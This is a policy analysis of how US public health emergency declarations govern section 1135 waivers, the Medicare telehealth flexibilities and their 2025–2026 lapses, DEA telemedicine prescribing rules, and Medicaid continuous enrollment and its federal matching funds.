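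The National Association of Medicaid Directors viewed the obstacle differently, accepting in *HHS must act immediately to institute public health emergency-like flexibilities* that the legal definition of a PHE "does not contemplate a cyberattack." That concedes too much, because Congress worded section 319 so loosely that a Secretary could plausibly apply it to an attack that kept patients from getting medicine. But a PHE declaration alone wouldn't have allowed section 1135 waivers, because the President would have had to make a declaration too.

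CMS found another way to relax some of the same rules. In *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident*, Tsai (2024) told states on March 15 that CMS would temporarily not enforce certain Medicaid requirements. States could make interim payments to affected providers based on each provider's past claims, then settle the difference once the actual claims came in. They could also give public notice and consult tribes after submitting a plan change instead of before. During COVID-19, states had sought relief from the same notice and consultation rules through section 1135.

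The missing declarations therefore mattered less than the hospitals' complaint suggests, at least for Medicaid, although CMS's relief was narrow and ran only through June 30, 2024. Section 1135 waivers also wouldn't have covered the rules that commercial insurers set for their own customers.

When an agency informally decides not to enforce a rule, the rule stays in place, so providers and states must rely on the agency's promise not to enforce it. This approach also bypasses the safeguards in section 1135, including the advance notice to Congress and the later report. If the test for an emergency power is too hard to meet, an agency under pressure may use a method with fewer checks.

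### April 10, 2023, when one declaration ended

The COVID-19 waivers raised the opposite problem when one of the paired declarations ended before the other. On April 10, 2023, President Biden signed H.J. Res. 7, which became U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–3* (2023). Its single operative sentence ended the national emergency that President Trump had declared on March 13, 2020, but did not end the PHE.

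A section 1135 waiver ends on "the termination of the applicable declaration of emergency or disaster." The COVID-19 waivers had followed the national emergency declaration, and Baker (2020) wrote in *HHS, States use Section 1135 Emergency Waivers to Meet COVID-19 Challenges* that this declaration empowered Secretary Azar to issue them. When it ended, a hospital could reasonably have wondered whether every waiver had lapsed.

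CMS said that the end of the national emergency would not end existing waivers, which "would remain in place until the end of the federal PHE," as quoted in the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *End of National Emergency but Continuation of Public Health Emergency* (2023). CMS stressed that the PHE and the national emergency were different. That was true, but it didn't explain how the waivers could continue without the national emergency, since section 1135 requires a presidential declaration as well as a PHE.

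The Illinois association explained that President Trump had also declared a Stafford Act emergency on March 13, 2020, which H.J. Res. 7 didn't affect. Section 1135 allows the President's declaration to be made under either the Stafford Act or the National Emergencies Act, so the emergency period continued.

This explanation fits the definition well but leaves some doubt about the word "applicable." The waivers reached back to March 1, 2020, the effective date of the national emergency. FEMA's incident period for COVID-19 began earlier, on January 20. If HHS had been relying on the Stafford Act, it could apparently have made the waivers retroactive to January 27, when the PHE began. That suggests HHS was relying on the national emergency in 2020.

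Still, section 1135 doesn't require the Secretary to choose one presidential declaration and depend on it alone. If two declarations cover the same event, both can be applicable, and the better reading is probably that the waivers last until both have ended. The Secretary could also have issued new waivers under the Stafford Act after two days' notice, so a ruling that the old ones had lapsed would have changed little. The question stopped mattering for future care when the PHE ended on May 11.

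### Weighing the second declaration

Section 1135 waivers can suspend penalties for transferring an unstable patient and relax checks that protect nursing-home residents. It is reasonable to require two declarations so that more than one person has to judge whether the waivers are justified, especially because the test for a PHE is loose.

Requiring both declarations also separates long, slow emergencies from sudden ones. If a PHE alone were enough, each renewal of the opioid PHE would have kept the waiver power available across the country, whether or not any hospital was struggling to follow the rules. In Washington, the President's declaration limited the waivers to the part of the state that was burning, which the Secretary's determination did not do.

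Requiring a second official adds less scrutiny than it seems to, however. Under the Stafford Act, the President decides whether a state needs federal disaster aid. Governor Ferguson's office said the Washington declaration opened help with evacuation, shelter, food, water, and search and rescue, and didn't mention Medicare. The President was judging the size of the fire, and his decision also made the waivers possible. An NEA declaration is a better check because the President has to name section 1135. But the Secretary works for the President under both laws, so neither provides an independent reviewer.

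The check is even weaker when an emergency ends. FEMA closed the Washington emergency period on August 29, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Gov. Ferguson* reported, while some fires were still burning. The waivers didn't end that day, because section 1135 refers to the end of the declaration itself, which can come years later. CMS told Washington and Hawaii that the waivers would end with the PHE. So when the President uses the Stafford Act, the Secretary decides almost alone how long the waiver power lasts.

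Delay is the most obvious drawback. The second declaration followed the first by three days in the Washington fires, 14 days in Hawaii and 42 days for COVID-19. For Washington's floods of December 2025, the gap was 11 days, according to the dates in Miller's *Approval of Federal Section 1135 Waiver Requests* (2026). Not all of this delay is due to pairing, since a Secretary acting alone might have been just as slow in Hawaii. In the COVID-19 case, though, the PHE came first, and the waivers could not start until the President made his declaration.

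Pairing also confuses the people who use it. CMS's letters to Washington and Hawaii both cite the National Emergencies Act, although the President made the declarations under the Stafford Act. The Washington letter dates the President's action August 3, while the Secretary's waiver dates it August 4. The Hawaii letter gives April 15, which is eight days after the declaration. The Hawaii Governor's Office's *FEMA Affirms Presidential Major Disaster Declaration For Hawai‘i* (2026) reported FEMA's announcement that day. The errors don't affect whether the waivers are valid, because a declaration under either law is enough, but they would matter if someone needed to know which declaration had to end for the waivers to stop.

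Private drug plans' duties also depend on which declarations are in force. CMS (2026) told plans that during any PHE they must make sure displaced members can get drugs at out-of-network pharmacies. Plans must reimburse evacuated members for refills only in areas covered by both declarations.

On balance, pairing is useful mainly because it limits where the waiver power applies and which PHEs can trigger it. Most of the finer limits on waivers come from other parts of section 1135, such as the list of waivable rules, the 72-hour limit and the requirement that each waiver be necessary. Congress could keep those and replace the President's declaration with a separate finding by the Secretary that providers in a named area can't comply with particular rules. The Secretary already sends Congress a certification that comes close to this. A separate finding would address the waivers directly and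 could be quicker, but it would no longer require a second official to act, and it would limit the area only if the Secretary drew the boundary carefully.

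## Moving telehealth rules off the emergency and onto fixed dates

In March 2020, HHS used a section 1135 waiver to let Medicare pay for video visits with patients in their own homes anywhere in the country, which Medicare's rules had rarely allowed before. The PHE behind the waiver ended on May 11, 2023, but most of the relaxed rules were still in force in December 2026 because Congress had given them their own end dates. Decoupling means changing the law so that a program no longer depends on the emergency declaration. It spared patients a sudden cutoff in 2023, but the relaxed rules then lapsed twice, in 2025 and 2026, while Congress was fighting over government funding.

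### Medicare's ordinary limits on telehealth

Telehealth is care that a provider delivers from a different location, usually by video or phone. Section 1834(m) of the Social Security Act sets Medicare's permanent limits on it. According to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organization KFF, Medicare generally covered telehealth only for patients in rural areas, and even they had to travel to an approved "originating site," such as a clinic or doctor's office, to use it.

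Medicare also restricted who could bill for telehealth. Doctors, physician assistants, clinical psychologists and clinical social workers could, but physical therapists couldn't. The visit needed a two-way video link, so a phone call didn't count. Medicare covered a short list of services, including office visits, psychotherapy and preventive screening.

A few exceptions existed before the pandemic and don't depend on an emergency. A 2018 law let clinicians in certain accountable care organizations (groups of providers that share responsibility for the cost and quality of care) treat patients at home by telehealth. Congress lifted the location limits for treating substance use disorders the same year. Since 2020, private Medicare plans have been able to include more telehealth in their basic benefits.

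### Three legal changes in March 2020

Congress widened section 1135 in three steps. On March 6, a supplemental spending law let the HHS Secretary waive the originating-site and equipment rules during the COVID-19 public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service noted that the waiver could cover patients with any condition, not only COVID-19.

At first, the waiver covered only practitioners who had an existing relationship with the patient. Under the Families First Coronavirus Response Act, enacted March 18, this meant the patient had received Medicare-covered care from the same practitioner or group practice in the previous three years. The CARES Act of March 27 removed this condition and let the Secretary waive any requirement in section 1834(m). HHS could then allow phone-only visits and let physical therapists bill for telehealth.

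Payment was only one of the legal obstacles to telehealth. A psychiatrist who met a new Medicare patient over FaceTime in April 2020 and prescribed Adderall relied on three changes. The Medicare waiver let her get paid, an exception in drug law let her prescribe without an in-person exam, and HHS had promised not to penalize her for using FaceTime. Each change had its own legal basis and ended separately.

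The drug-law exception comes from the Ryan Haight Act of 2008. Congress named it after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The Act normally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a practitioner prescribes a controlled drug online. Controlled drugs are those with a risk of abuse. Schedule II includes stimulants such as Adderall, and Schedules III to V cover drugs the law treats as less risky, such as Xanax.

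One of the Act's seven exceptions applies during a PHE and does not require a presidential declaration. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used it in two letters to practitioners in March 2020, according to DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025).

The privacy change was the least formal. The section 1135 privacy waiver has a 72-hour limit, so it was little help to a therapist working from home for months. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the health privacy law HIPAA, left the privacy rules in place but announced that it wouldn't penalize providers who used everyday video apps in good faith. The office chose to tie this promise to the PHE, and when the PHE ended, it gave providers another 90 days, until August 9, 2023, to switch to compliant services.

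| | Medicare payment | Controlled drugs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in 2020 | Section 1135 waiver, a power that ordinarily needs paired declarations | Exception that needs a section 319 determination | Agency discretion over penalties |
| After the PHE | Congress set new end dates | DEA and HHS issued four extensions under a different exception | 90-day transition |
| December 2026 | Relaxed rules run to December 31, 2027 | Permanent rule starts January 1, 2027 | Ordinary enforcement since August 2023 |

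### Use, spending and fraud

In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the share of eligible people who used telehealth rose from 6.9 percent in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7 percent in the second. By the second quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 12.5 percent. KFF describes that as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but the real increase is probably larger because the baseline, the first quarter of 2020, includes the opening weeks of the waiver.

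The old rules favored rural patients, but in 2024 telehealth use was higher among urban Medicare beneficiaries (26 percent) than rural ones (19 percent). KFF attributes this partly to poor broadband in rural areas. Use was also higher among people who had qualified for Medicare through a long-term disability (36 percent) than among those who had qualified by age (23 percent). Among people enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, who tend to have very low incomes, 35 percent used telehealth, compared with 23 percent of other beneficiaries.

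These figures show who used telehealth, but not whether those patients would otherwise have gone without care. Some research cited by KFF suggests a benefit: it linked better access to telehealth with fewer emergency department visits and more regular use of certain medications.

The evidence on spending is mixed. Researchers compared regions and health systems with more and less telehealth use and found modest increases in visits and spending per person, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of telehealth from other differences between the places. HHS relaxed the rules for the whole country at once, so no group of Medicare patients remained under the old rules for comparison. A pilot program could have started in some regions before others and given a clearer answer, although in March 2020 that would have meant withholding remote care during an outbreak.

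The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the latest extension would cost $3.8 billion from 2026 to 2028. But going back to the old rules wouldn't necessarily make each visit cheaper. Medicare pays the remote provider less when the patient is at a clinic, but it also pays the clinic a facility fee, so the total is generally higher than for a visit at home.

Fraud was another worry, and government agencies have sued several telehealth companies over false claims. HHS's inspector general, its internal watchdog, studied billing from the first year of the pandemic. According to KFF, the office found that 0.2 percent of the providers who billed for telehealth had excessive billing patterns that posed a high risk to Medicare. Clinicians generally followed Medicare's rules when they provided office-type visits by telehealth.

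This is fairly good evidence against widespread abuse in that first year. But a search for extreme billing would miss a practice that added one unneeded phone call for each patient, and the results are weak evidence about companies that later built their business around telehealth. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended that Medicare apply extra scrutiny to clinicians who bill for unusually many telehealth services and require an in-person visit before paying for expensive tests or equipment.

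### Six extensions and two lapses

In December 2020, Congress made one part of the expansion permanent by ending the location limits for mental health care. The law requires patients to see their provider in person within six months before the first telehealth visit and every year after that, but Congress has kept postponing this requirement, which is now due to start in January 2028.

For most other care, Congress extended the relaxed rules through spending laws. Health Law Advisor's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions* describes several of these laws.

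| Law enacted | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2022 | 151 days after the PHE ends |
| December 29, 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 21, 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

The March 2022 law weakened the link to the emergency but didn't remove it, since patients still couldn't know when the 151 days would begin. The December 2022 law removed the link by setting a fixed date. Congress passed it more than four months before the PHE ended, so the Secretary could end the PHE without cutting off telehealth.

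The next three extensions were much shorter. The one from December 2024 added 90 days, the length of a single PHE renewal. The other two expired on the same days as much of the government's funding, so if Congress failed to pass a spending bill, the telehealth rules would end too.

The relaxed rules lapsed on October 1, 2025, when the government shut down, and most of the old limits returned. Congress restored the relaxed rules on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. They lapsed again the next day. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* explains that this happened because the Senate had passed a revised spending bill on January 30, with a separate arrangement for Homeland Security funding, and the House wasn't in session to approve it. The House passed the bill on February 3, and President Trump signed it that day.

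When the rules first lapsed, telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24 percent within 17 days, according to a Brown University analysis of electronic medical records that DEA cited. The drop was close to 40 percent or more in several states, including Florida and New York. The national figure probably understates the effect on the services that lost coverage, because it includes mental health care, which was exempt. It also counts only telehealth visits, so it doesn't measure how many patients saw someone in person instead.

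The current end date, December 31, 2027, is less exposed to a shutdown because it falls three months after the federal fiscal year ends. A funding gap on October 1 wouldn't end the telehealth rules by itself, but Congress would still have to act by the end of December to extend them. The CONNECT for Health Act of 2025, which would make several of the main changes permanent, had no vote scheduled when KFF updated its guide in March 2026.

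CMS has made some changes permanent by regulation, such as removing limits on how often nursing-home patients can have telehealth visits. But an agency can't override the statute. If Congress lets the relaxed rules expire, the removal of those limits will apply only to the places, providers and services that the old law allowed.

### Claims from the two lapses

When the rules expired on October 1, 2025, providers didn't know whether Medicare would ever pay for the visits they were providing. CMS told the private contractors that process Medicare claims to hold the affected ones. CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for October 1, 2025* (2025) described this as standard practice when payment provisions expire, normally for up to ten business days. Medicare doesn't usually pay a claim for at least 14 days, so a short hold has little effect on providers.

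In mid-October, CMS was holding all claims under Medicare's physician fee schedule, including those for in-person care, because other payment provisions had expired along with the telehealth ones, according to CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for October 15, 2025* (2025). Six days later, with the shutdown still going on, CMS released most of those claims but kept holding telehealth claims that it couldn't confirm were for mental health care, according to its *MLN Connects Newsletter for October 21, 2025* (2025).

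CMS had trouble sorting those claims. Congress had made telehealth payment permanent for mental health visits and for clinicians in exempt accountable care organizations, but it hadn't made sure that CMS could tell these services from the temporary ones. Some providers leave a mental health diagnosis off a claim to protect the patient's privacy, and CMS's systems couldn't identify every clinician who belonged to an exempt organization. CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for November 7, 2025* (2025) announced that the agency would return the remaining claims and that providers could resubmit any that met the law's requirements. Providers who were entitled to payment therefore had to wait more than a month and then file again.

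Patients also carried some of the risk. CMS suggested that practitioners consider giving patients a notice that Medicare might not pay. The American Medical Association's *Advocacy Update* warned that if Congress didn't restore the rules retroactively, doctors could bill patients who had signed the notice.

Congress restored the telehealth rules, although the provisions did not expressly state a retroactive date, according to Mondaq's *Climbing Back Up the Telehealth Cliff*. CMS treated them as effective from October 1. In its *MLN Connects Newsletter for November 21, 2025*, CMS told practitioners to resubmit returned claims. It also encouraged them to find patients who had paid for newly covered visits, bill Medicare instead and refund any overpayment.

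The second lapse caused less trouble because it was short and providers knew what had happened the first time. But *Telehealth Flexibility Extension* (2026), from the Medicare contractor Noridian, shows that Noridian was still waiting for instructions on February 4, the day after the new law. McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* referred providers to updated CMS guidance for confirmation that Medicare would pay for visits during the gap.

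Retroactive payment compensated providers who had kept seeing patients and could afford to wait. It did nothing for patients whose appointments never took place.

### Remote prescribing after the emergency

DEA faced a similar deadline in May 2023 because its exception applied only during a PHE. That March, it had proposed two permanent rules for some remote prescribing, which drew 38,369 public comments, many asking for changes. As the end of the COVID-19 PHE approached, DEA and HHS switched to another exception in the Ryan Haight Act. It lets them jointly permit remote prescribing in circumstances they find consistent with public health and with effective controls against the diversion of drugs to illegal use.

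This separate finding addresses prescribing directly. DEA might have tried to keep using the PHE exception by citing the opioid emergency, which was still in force. Remote prescribing of Adderall would then have depended on renewals of an emergency about opioids.

DEA and HHS first extended the relaxed telehealth rules on May 10, 2023, one day before the PHE ended. That extension ran through November 11, with another year for patients who had begun remote care by then. Three more extensions kept the full set of relaxed rules in place through the end of 2024, then 2025, then 2026. The fourth extension appeared in the Federal Register on December 31, 2025, the day the third expired.

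DEA justified that fourth extension partly with unpublished data from 258 health care organizations. In those data, more than 7 million of about 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024, or roughly 16 percent, came without a prior in-person evaluation. DEA got the figure from an interested party's summary, so it is a rough guide at best. If it is approximately right, an abrupt return to the old rule would have affected many patients.

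The permanent replacement came on December 2, 2026, in DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). Congress had provided for such a registration in the 2008 Act. From January 1, 2027, one type of special registration will cover Schedules III to V. A second, for psychiatrists and certain other specialists, will also cover Schedule II. Practitioners who have examined the patient in person don't need either.

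Prescribers must also check state databases of patients' prescriptions and hold a $55 DEA telemedicine registration for each state where they treat patients. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that DEA dropped proposals to limit remote prescriptions to half of a practitioner's Schedule II prescriptions and to require the prescriber and patient to be in the same state for those drugs.

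DEA's transition keeps the temporary prescribing authority in place through August 15, 2027, and lets practitioners who apply by then keep prescribing while they wait for a decision. Kuntz reports that DEA expects to open applications by June 15, which would give practitioners two months to apply.

The rule hasn't settled the argument about safety. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) quotes Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, as saying that a rural patient might otherwise face a six-hour drive to keep a prescription. But Dan Reck, who runs an opioid treatment company, told DEA in 2023 that some telehealth-only providers would become "buprenorphine mills" without regular in-person visits and drug testing. (Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction but is itself an opioid.) Reck's company competes with those providers, but his concern is close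 to the one that led Congress to pass the Act. Some of the new checks also won't start for years, since pharmacies don't have to report these prescriptions to DEA until 2028 and prescribers don't have to until 2032.

### Depending on Congress instead of the Secretary

The emergency waiver let the government try telehealth coverage on a scale that Congress had never approved in ordinary times. Nearly half of the people in traditional Medicare used telehealth within months. By the time the PHE was ending, lawmakers could consider evidence from actual patients, bills and audits in deciding what to keep.

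Congress could also adjust the policy in ways that a Secretary renewing a PHE could not. The February 2026 law requires billing codes that identify visits through virtual platforms, which should make later studies and audits easier. It also requires guidance on telehealth for people with limited English. A PHE renewal would have continued the old waiver without a cost estimate or a vote.

For patients who needed steady access, though, fixed dates were less reliable than the emergency. The Secretary could keep the waiver power available by signing a renewal every 90 days, while an extension by Congress needed both houses and the President, usually as part of a bill in which telehealth was a minor item. Neither lapse came from a decision that telehealth was unsafe or too expensive.

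DEA's extensions were also temporary and often late, but they left no gap, because two agencies could issue them without waiting for a spending bill. Congress could give CMS a similar power to continue the Medicare rules for a limited time once it made a finding about access and cost. Congress would then give up some control over spending, a real objection when an extension costs billions of dollars.

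A longer term is the simpler remedy, and Congress has already used it for Acute Hospital Care at Home, a program that pays hospitals to treat at home patients who would otherwise need a hospital bed. Hospital at Home lapsed with telehealth in October 2025, and CMS returned claims for both. The February 2026 law extended the program to September 30, 2030, almost three years beyond the telehealth date. Hospitals need staff and equipment for it, and few would invest in them for a 90-day extension. But September 30 is also the last day of the fiscal year, so a shutdown in 2030 could interrupt the program again.

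Congress could reduce that risk by choosing a date well away from funding deadlines and adding a wind-down period. DEA's first extension included one, giving existing patients an extra year. A similar clause in Medicare law would have let patients already using telehealth keep their appointments in October 2025 while Congress decided whether to cover new patients.

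## Tying Medicaid enrollment and federal money to the length of the emergency

During the COVID-19 PHE, states received extra Medicaid money on the condition that they keep almost everyone enrolled. The December 2022 law that gave Medicare telehealth a fixed end date also set fixed end dates for the extra money and the condition. Enrollment in Medicaid and CHIP grew from 71 million people in February 2020 to a record 94 million in April 2023 (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024, *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*). States then had to check whether each person in Medicaid still qualified.

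### The terms of section 6008

The 6.2-point increase in the federal matching rate came from section 6008 of the Families First Coronavirus Response Act. Every state could receive it on top of its regular rate, which for most groups of enrollees was at most 77 percent, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Families First Coronavirus Response Act* (2020). In the text that the U.S. Congress passed in March 2020, a state could receive the increase for a calendar quarter only if it met four conditions:

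- Its eligibility rules were no stricter than on January 1, 2020.
- Its premiums were no higher than on that date.
- It covered COVID-19 tests, vaccines and treatment at no cost to the patient.
- It kept everyone who was in Medicaid on March 18, 2020, or who joined later, unless the person asked to leave or moved out of the state.

The last condition is known as continuous enrollment, and CMS at first interpreted it strictly. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), CMS told states that they couldn't remove people for failing to pay premiums, or collect those premiums after the emergency. States usually had to continue full Medicaid benefits for people who turned 65 and joined Medicare. They also had to keep covering people whose citizenship or immigration status they hadn't managed to verify.

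Section 6008 used the definition of "emergency period" that Congress had added to section 1135 for COVID-19. That definition required only the Secretary's COVID-19 determination, not a presidential declaration, so the end of the national emergency in April 2023 did not affect the Medicaid money.

A new section 319 determination doesn't restart the Medicaid funding increase in section 6008. That section applied only to the COVID-19 emergency, so HHS's renewals of the opioid PHE haven't brought states any extra matching money. Congress also amended the section to end the increase on December 31, 2023, so even a new determination about COVID-19 wouldn't restart it. Congress would have to pass another law to give states a similar increase in the next pandemic.

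### What the increase was worth to a state

Take a state that spends $5 billion a quarter on care that qualifies for the increase. Its extra payment is:

0.062 × $5 billion = $310 million a quarter

KFF's *Fiscal Implications for Medicaid of Enhanced Federal Funding and Continuous Enrollment* (2023) explains that the increase excluded administrative costs and spending on adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, for whom the federal government already pays 90 percent. If $1 billion of the state's $5 billion went to expansion adults, the extra payment would be $248 million.

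Under the original law, payments to states continued through the end of the quarter in which the emergency ended, so a renewal that reached a few days into a new quarter added a full quarter's payment. If those terms had still applied when Secretary Becerra renewed the PHE on January 11, 2023, ending the emergency that day would have left payments in place through March 31. The 90-day renewal, to April 11, would have extended them through June 30. For the example state, those 11 days in April would have been worth $310 million.

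The enrollment condition ran only to the end of the month in which the emergency ended, so the end date determined how long states could collect the extra money after the condition lifted. If the emergency had ended on April 11, states could have started removing people on May 1 and still collected the extra money for two months. If it had ended on June 20, the condition and the money would both have stopped on June 30, and states would have had to recheck everyone without extra help. The two cutoffs were easy to confuse. *Medicaid Provisions in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023*, a summary from the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives the end of the month for both.

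The $310 million was not all gain, because the state also had to help pay for people it would otherwise have removed. Suppose the state's regular matching rate is 60 percent. The increase cuts the state's own share from 40 percent to 33.8 percent. If the people who stay on add X to quarterly spending, then:

net gain = $310 million − (0.338 × X)

The gain disappears when X reaches about $917 million, or 18 percent of the original spending. A state with a lower regular federal matching rate loses the gain at a lower X, because it pays more of the cost of each extra person.

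| Added spending per quarter | Net gain at a 50% regular rate | Net gain at a 60% regular rate | Net gain at a 77% regular rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $310 million | $310 million | $310 million |
| $500 million | $91 million | $141 million | $226 million |
| $1 billion | −$128 million | −$28 million | $142 million |

These figures assume that the increase applied to everyone who stayed enrolled. The state paid only 10 percent of the costs for expansion adults, so keeping them enrolled cost it much less. Spending also doesn't rise in proportion to enrollment, because some people need far more care than others.

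### Whether states came out ahead

In 2022, KFF estimated that states would receive $100.4 billion in extra federal money from January 2020 through September 2022, compared with $47.2 billion in added state costs. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Fiscal Relief Funding Offset More Than Twice the Cost to States* (2022) reported that the money exceeded the costs in every state.

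A later estimate is much less favorable. In *An Unfunded Mandate?*, Clemens and Mahajan (2026) put the states' share of continuous enrollment costs at $139.2 billion, only about $11.0 billion less than the extra money they received. The results varied widely, from a shortfall of $594 per resident in the state that did worst to a surplus of $838 per resident in the state that did best. They identify the regular matching rates as a key reason, which fits the arithmetic above.

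KFF's estimate is lower partly because it stopped six months before the condition ended, when enrollment was still growing. But two more quarters couldn't nearly triple the cost, so the two estimates probably also differ on how many people would have left Medicaid without the condition, or on how much their care cost. No one can observe either directly. Clemens and Mahajan could look back at what happened, so their estimate is the better guide to the whole period.

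KFF found that states' own Medicaid spending fell from $231 billion in 2019 to $214 billion in fiscal year 2020, and stayed below the 2019 level through fiscal year 2022 even though enrollment grew. This relieved state budgets, but we can't tell from these figures how much states would have spent if they had taken the federal money and been free to remove people who no longer qualified.

### The federal cost

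The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for Congress, had to guess how long the emergency would last. Its *Preliminary Estimate of the Effects of H.R. 6201* (2020) assumed that the declarations would stay in place through March 2021, roughly the middle of the scenarios it considered. CBO warned that the cost of the whole law could change by tens of billions of dollars depending on how long the emergency lasted. It estimated that the matching increase would cost about $50 billion, according to Roll Call's *CBO* (2020).

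KFF later estimated that states received over $117 billion from the increase by March 2023. The Foundation for Government Accountability, an advocacy group that opposed the enrollment condition, counts the overrun among CBO's worst blunders. In *Scoring CBO's Scores*, the group puts the cost of the matching increase alone at $71.9 billion and argues that CBO's $50 billion estimate was supposed to cover the added enrollment too.

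But most of the overrun on the matching increase came from the length of the emergency. CBO's estimate covered five quarters at about $10 billion each, while KFF's covers 13 at about $9 billion each. The comparison makes CBO's estimate look somewhat more accurate than it was, because KFF's figure leaves out the regular federal share of care for people who stayed on Medicaid only because of the continuous enrollment condition. Still, CBO was roughly right about the cost per quarter but far too low on the number of quarters, which depended on decisions the HHS Secretary hadn't yet made.

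### Enrollment and the uninsured

Park, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023* that Medicaid enrollment had grown by 19.5 million people, or 30 percent. Tolbert and Corallo, who included CHIP and counted through April 2023, put the growth at 23 million, or 32 percent. Enrollment grew by 45 percent among adults and 20 percent among children.

The continuous enrollment condition caused only part of this growth. Many adults joined Medicaid when the economy shut down in 2020, and several states expanded eligibility during the same years. The condition then kept people in Medicaid after their incomes recovered.

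The growth in enrollment also overstates how many people gained insurance, because some people who found jobs with health coverage or joined Medicare stayed in Medicaid as well. Surveys of the uninsured are a better measure, and they point to a real but smaller effect. Park and colleagues reported that the uninsured rate had fallen for both children and adults, reversing an earlier rise among children.

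Both sets of figures compare the country before and after March 2020, which is a weak way to isolate the effect of one law because jobs, incomes and other federal aid were also changing. Comparing states that accepted the condition with states that refused it would be more convincing, but no state refused. CMS (2023) recorded that all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the five territories were claiming the extra money on April 1, 2023.

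Comparing children's coverage across states may get around this problem. Before the condition ended, 24 states already let all children in Medicaid and CHIP keep their coverage for a year at a time, even if their family's income changed. Another 17 states and the District of Columbia gave no children that protection. Continuous enrollment was a bigger change in the second group, so researchers could check whether children's coverage improved more there.

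Effects on health are harder to establish than effects on coverage. Park and colleagues cite research in which people with continuous coverage had fewer unmet medical needs and better health. But people who keep their coverage may differ in other ways from people who lose it, such as having steadier jobs or housing, and researchers have to account for those differences before attributing better health to insurance. For 2020 to 2023, they would also have to separate Medicaid's effects from those of the virus and postponed care.

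### Section 5131 and the fixed dates

Congress stopped tying the Medicaid terms to the public health emergency in section 5131 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which President Biden signed on December 29, 2022. Under the amended text, published as U.S. Congress' *Families First Coronavirus Response Act* (2023), continuous enrollment ended on March 31, 2023, and the extra federal money shrank in steps until the end of that year.

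The table below compares the old and new schedules for the state that spends $5 billion a quarter. The last column assumes that the PHE would still have ended on May 11.

| Quarter of 2023 | Extra percentage points | Payment under section 5131 | Payment under the 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6.2 | $310 million | $310 million |
| April to June | 5.0 | $250 million | $310 million |
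| July to September | 2.5 | $125 million | None |
| October to December | 1.5 | $75 million | None |

After March, the state would receive $450 million under the new terms instead of $310 million under the old ones, and it could start removing people from Medicaid on April 1 instead of June 1. The new terms also gave states three months' notice of the April date, which no renewal of the emergency could change. That notice was perhaps the most useful part for their budgets.

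Congress attached new conditions to the smaller increases. A state had to follow all federal rules for checking eligibility and try to keep enrollees' contact details current, for example by using the Postal Service's change-of-address database. If a letter came back undelivered, the state had to try to reach the person another way, such as by phone or text, before removing them from Medicaid. The limits on stricter eligibility rules and higher premiums stayed in place until the money ended.

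Separate reporting rules applied even to states that gave up the extra money. From April 2023 through June 2024, each state had to report monthly how many eligibility reviews it had started, how many people it had renewed or removed, and how many removals were for procedural reasons. States also had to report how long callers waited at their call centers and how many hung up. CMS had to publish the data.

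Park and colleagues describe two sets of penalties. Under one, a state that failed to report lost a quarter of a percentage point from its regular matching rate, and the cut grew with each further quarter it missed, up to one full point. For a state with $5 billion of spending a quarter, the first cut costs $12.5 million and the largest $50 million a quarter.

The second set also covered states that broke the rules for checking eligibility. CMS could require a state to submit a corrective plan within 14 days. If the state didn't submit the plan or carry it out, CMS could order it to stop removing people for procedural reasons and fine it up to $100,000 a day. The fine was small for a state Medicaid budget, at most about $9 million a quarter. The power to halt removals mattered more because it protected people who might still qualify.

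These powers took effect on April 1, 2023, but CMS didn't publish its rule on how it would use them until December 6, eight months after states could start removing people from Medicaid.

### The eligibility checks of 2023 and 2024

States could start the first reviews in February, March or April 2023. They had 12 months to start reviewing everyone and 14 months to finish. Officials called this process "unwinding." No state had ever had to review so many people at once, and NCSL noted that Medicaid agencies also had high staff turnover.

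Tolbert and Corallo collected the results through June 2024, when nearly all states had finished. States had renewed coverage for over 56 million people and removed over 25 million, or 31 percent of those they reviewed.

About 69 percent of the removals, or 17 million people, were for paperwork or procedural reasons. CMS defines a procedural removal as one for reasons unrelated to whether the person meets the eligibility criteria, such as not returning a renewal form. States therefore made most removals without finding the person ineligible, and may never have learned whether the person still qualified. The 17 million figure isn't a count of people who wrongly lost coverage, because some had probably found other insurance and ignored the renewal letter, while others never received it or couldn't complete the form in time.

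The results also depended heavily on the state:

- Montana removed 57 percent of the people it reviewed, and Utah, Idaho, Oklahoma and Texas each removed more than half.
- North Carolina, Maine, Oregon, California and Connecticut each removed fewer than 20 percent.

Automation seems to explain some of the difference. A state can renew people's coverage using data it already holds, such as wage records, without sending them a form. Nationally, 61 percent of successful renewals happened this way. The share was at least 90 percent in North Carolina and no more than 11 percent in Texas. But it was equally low in Pennsylvania, which wasn't among the five states with the highest removal rates, so automation can't explain everything. Tolbert and Corallo also point to differences in state policies and computer capacity.

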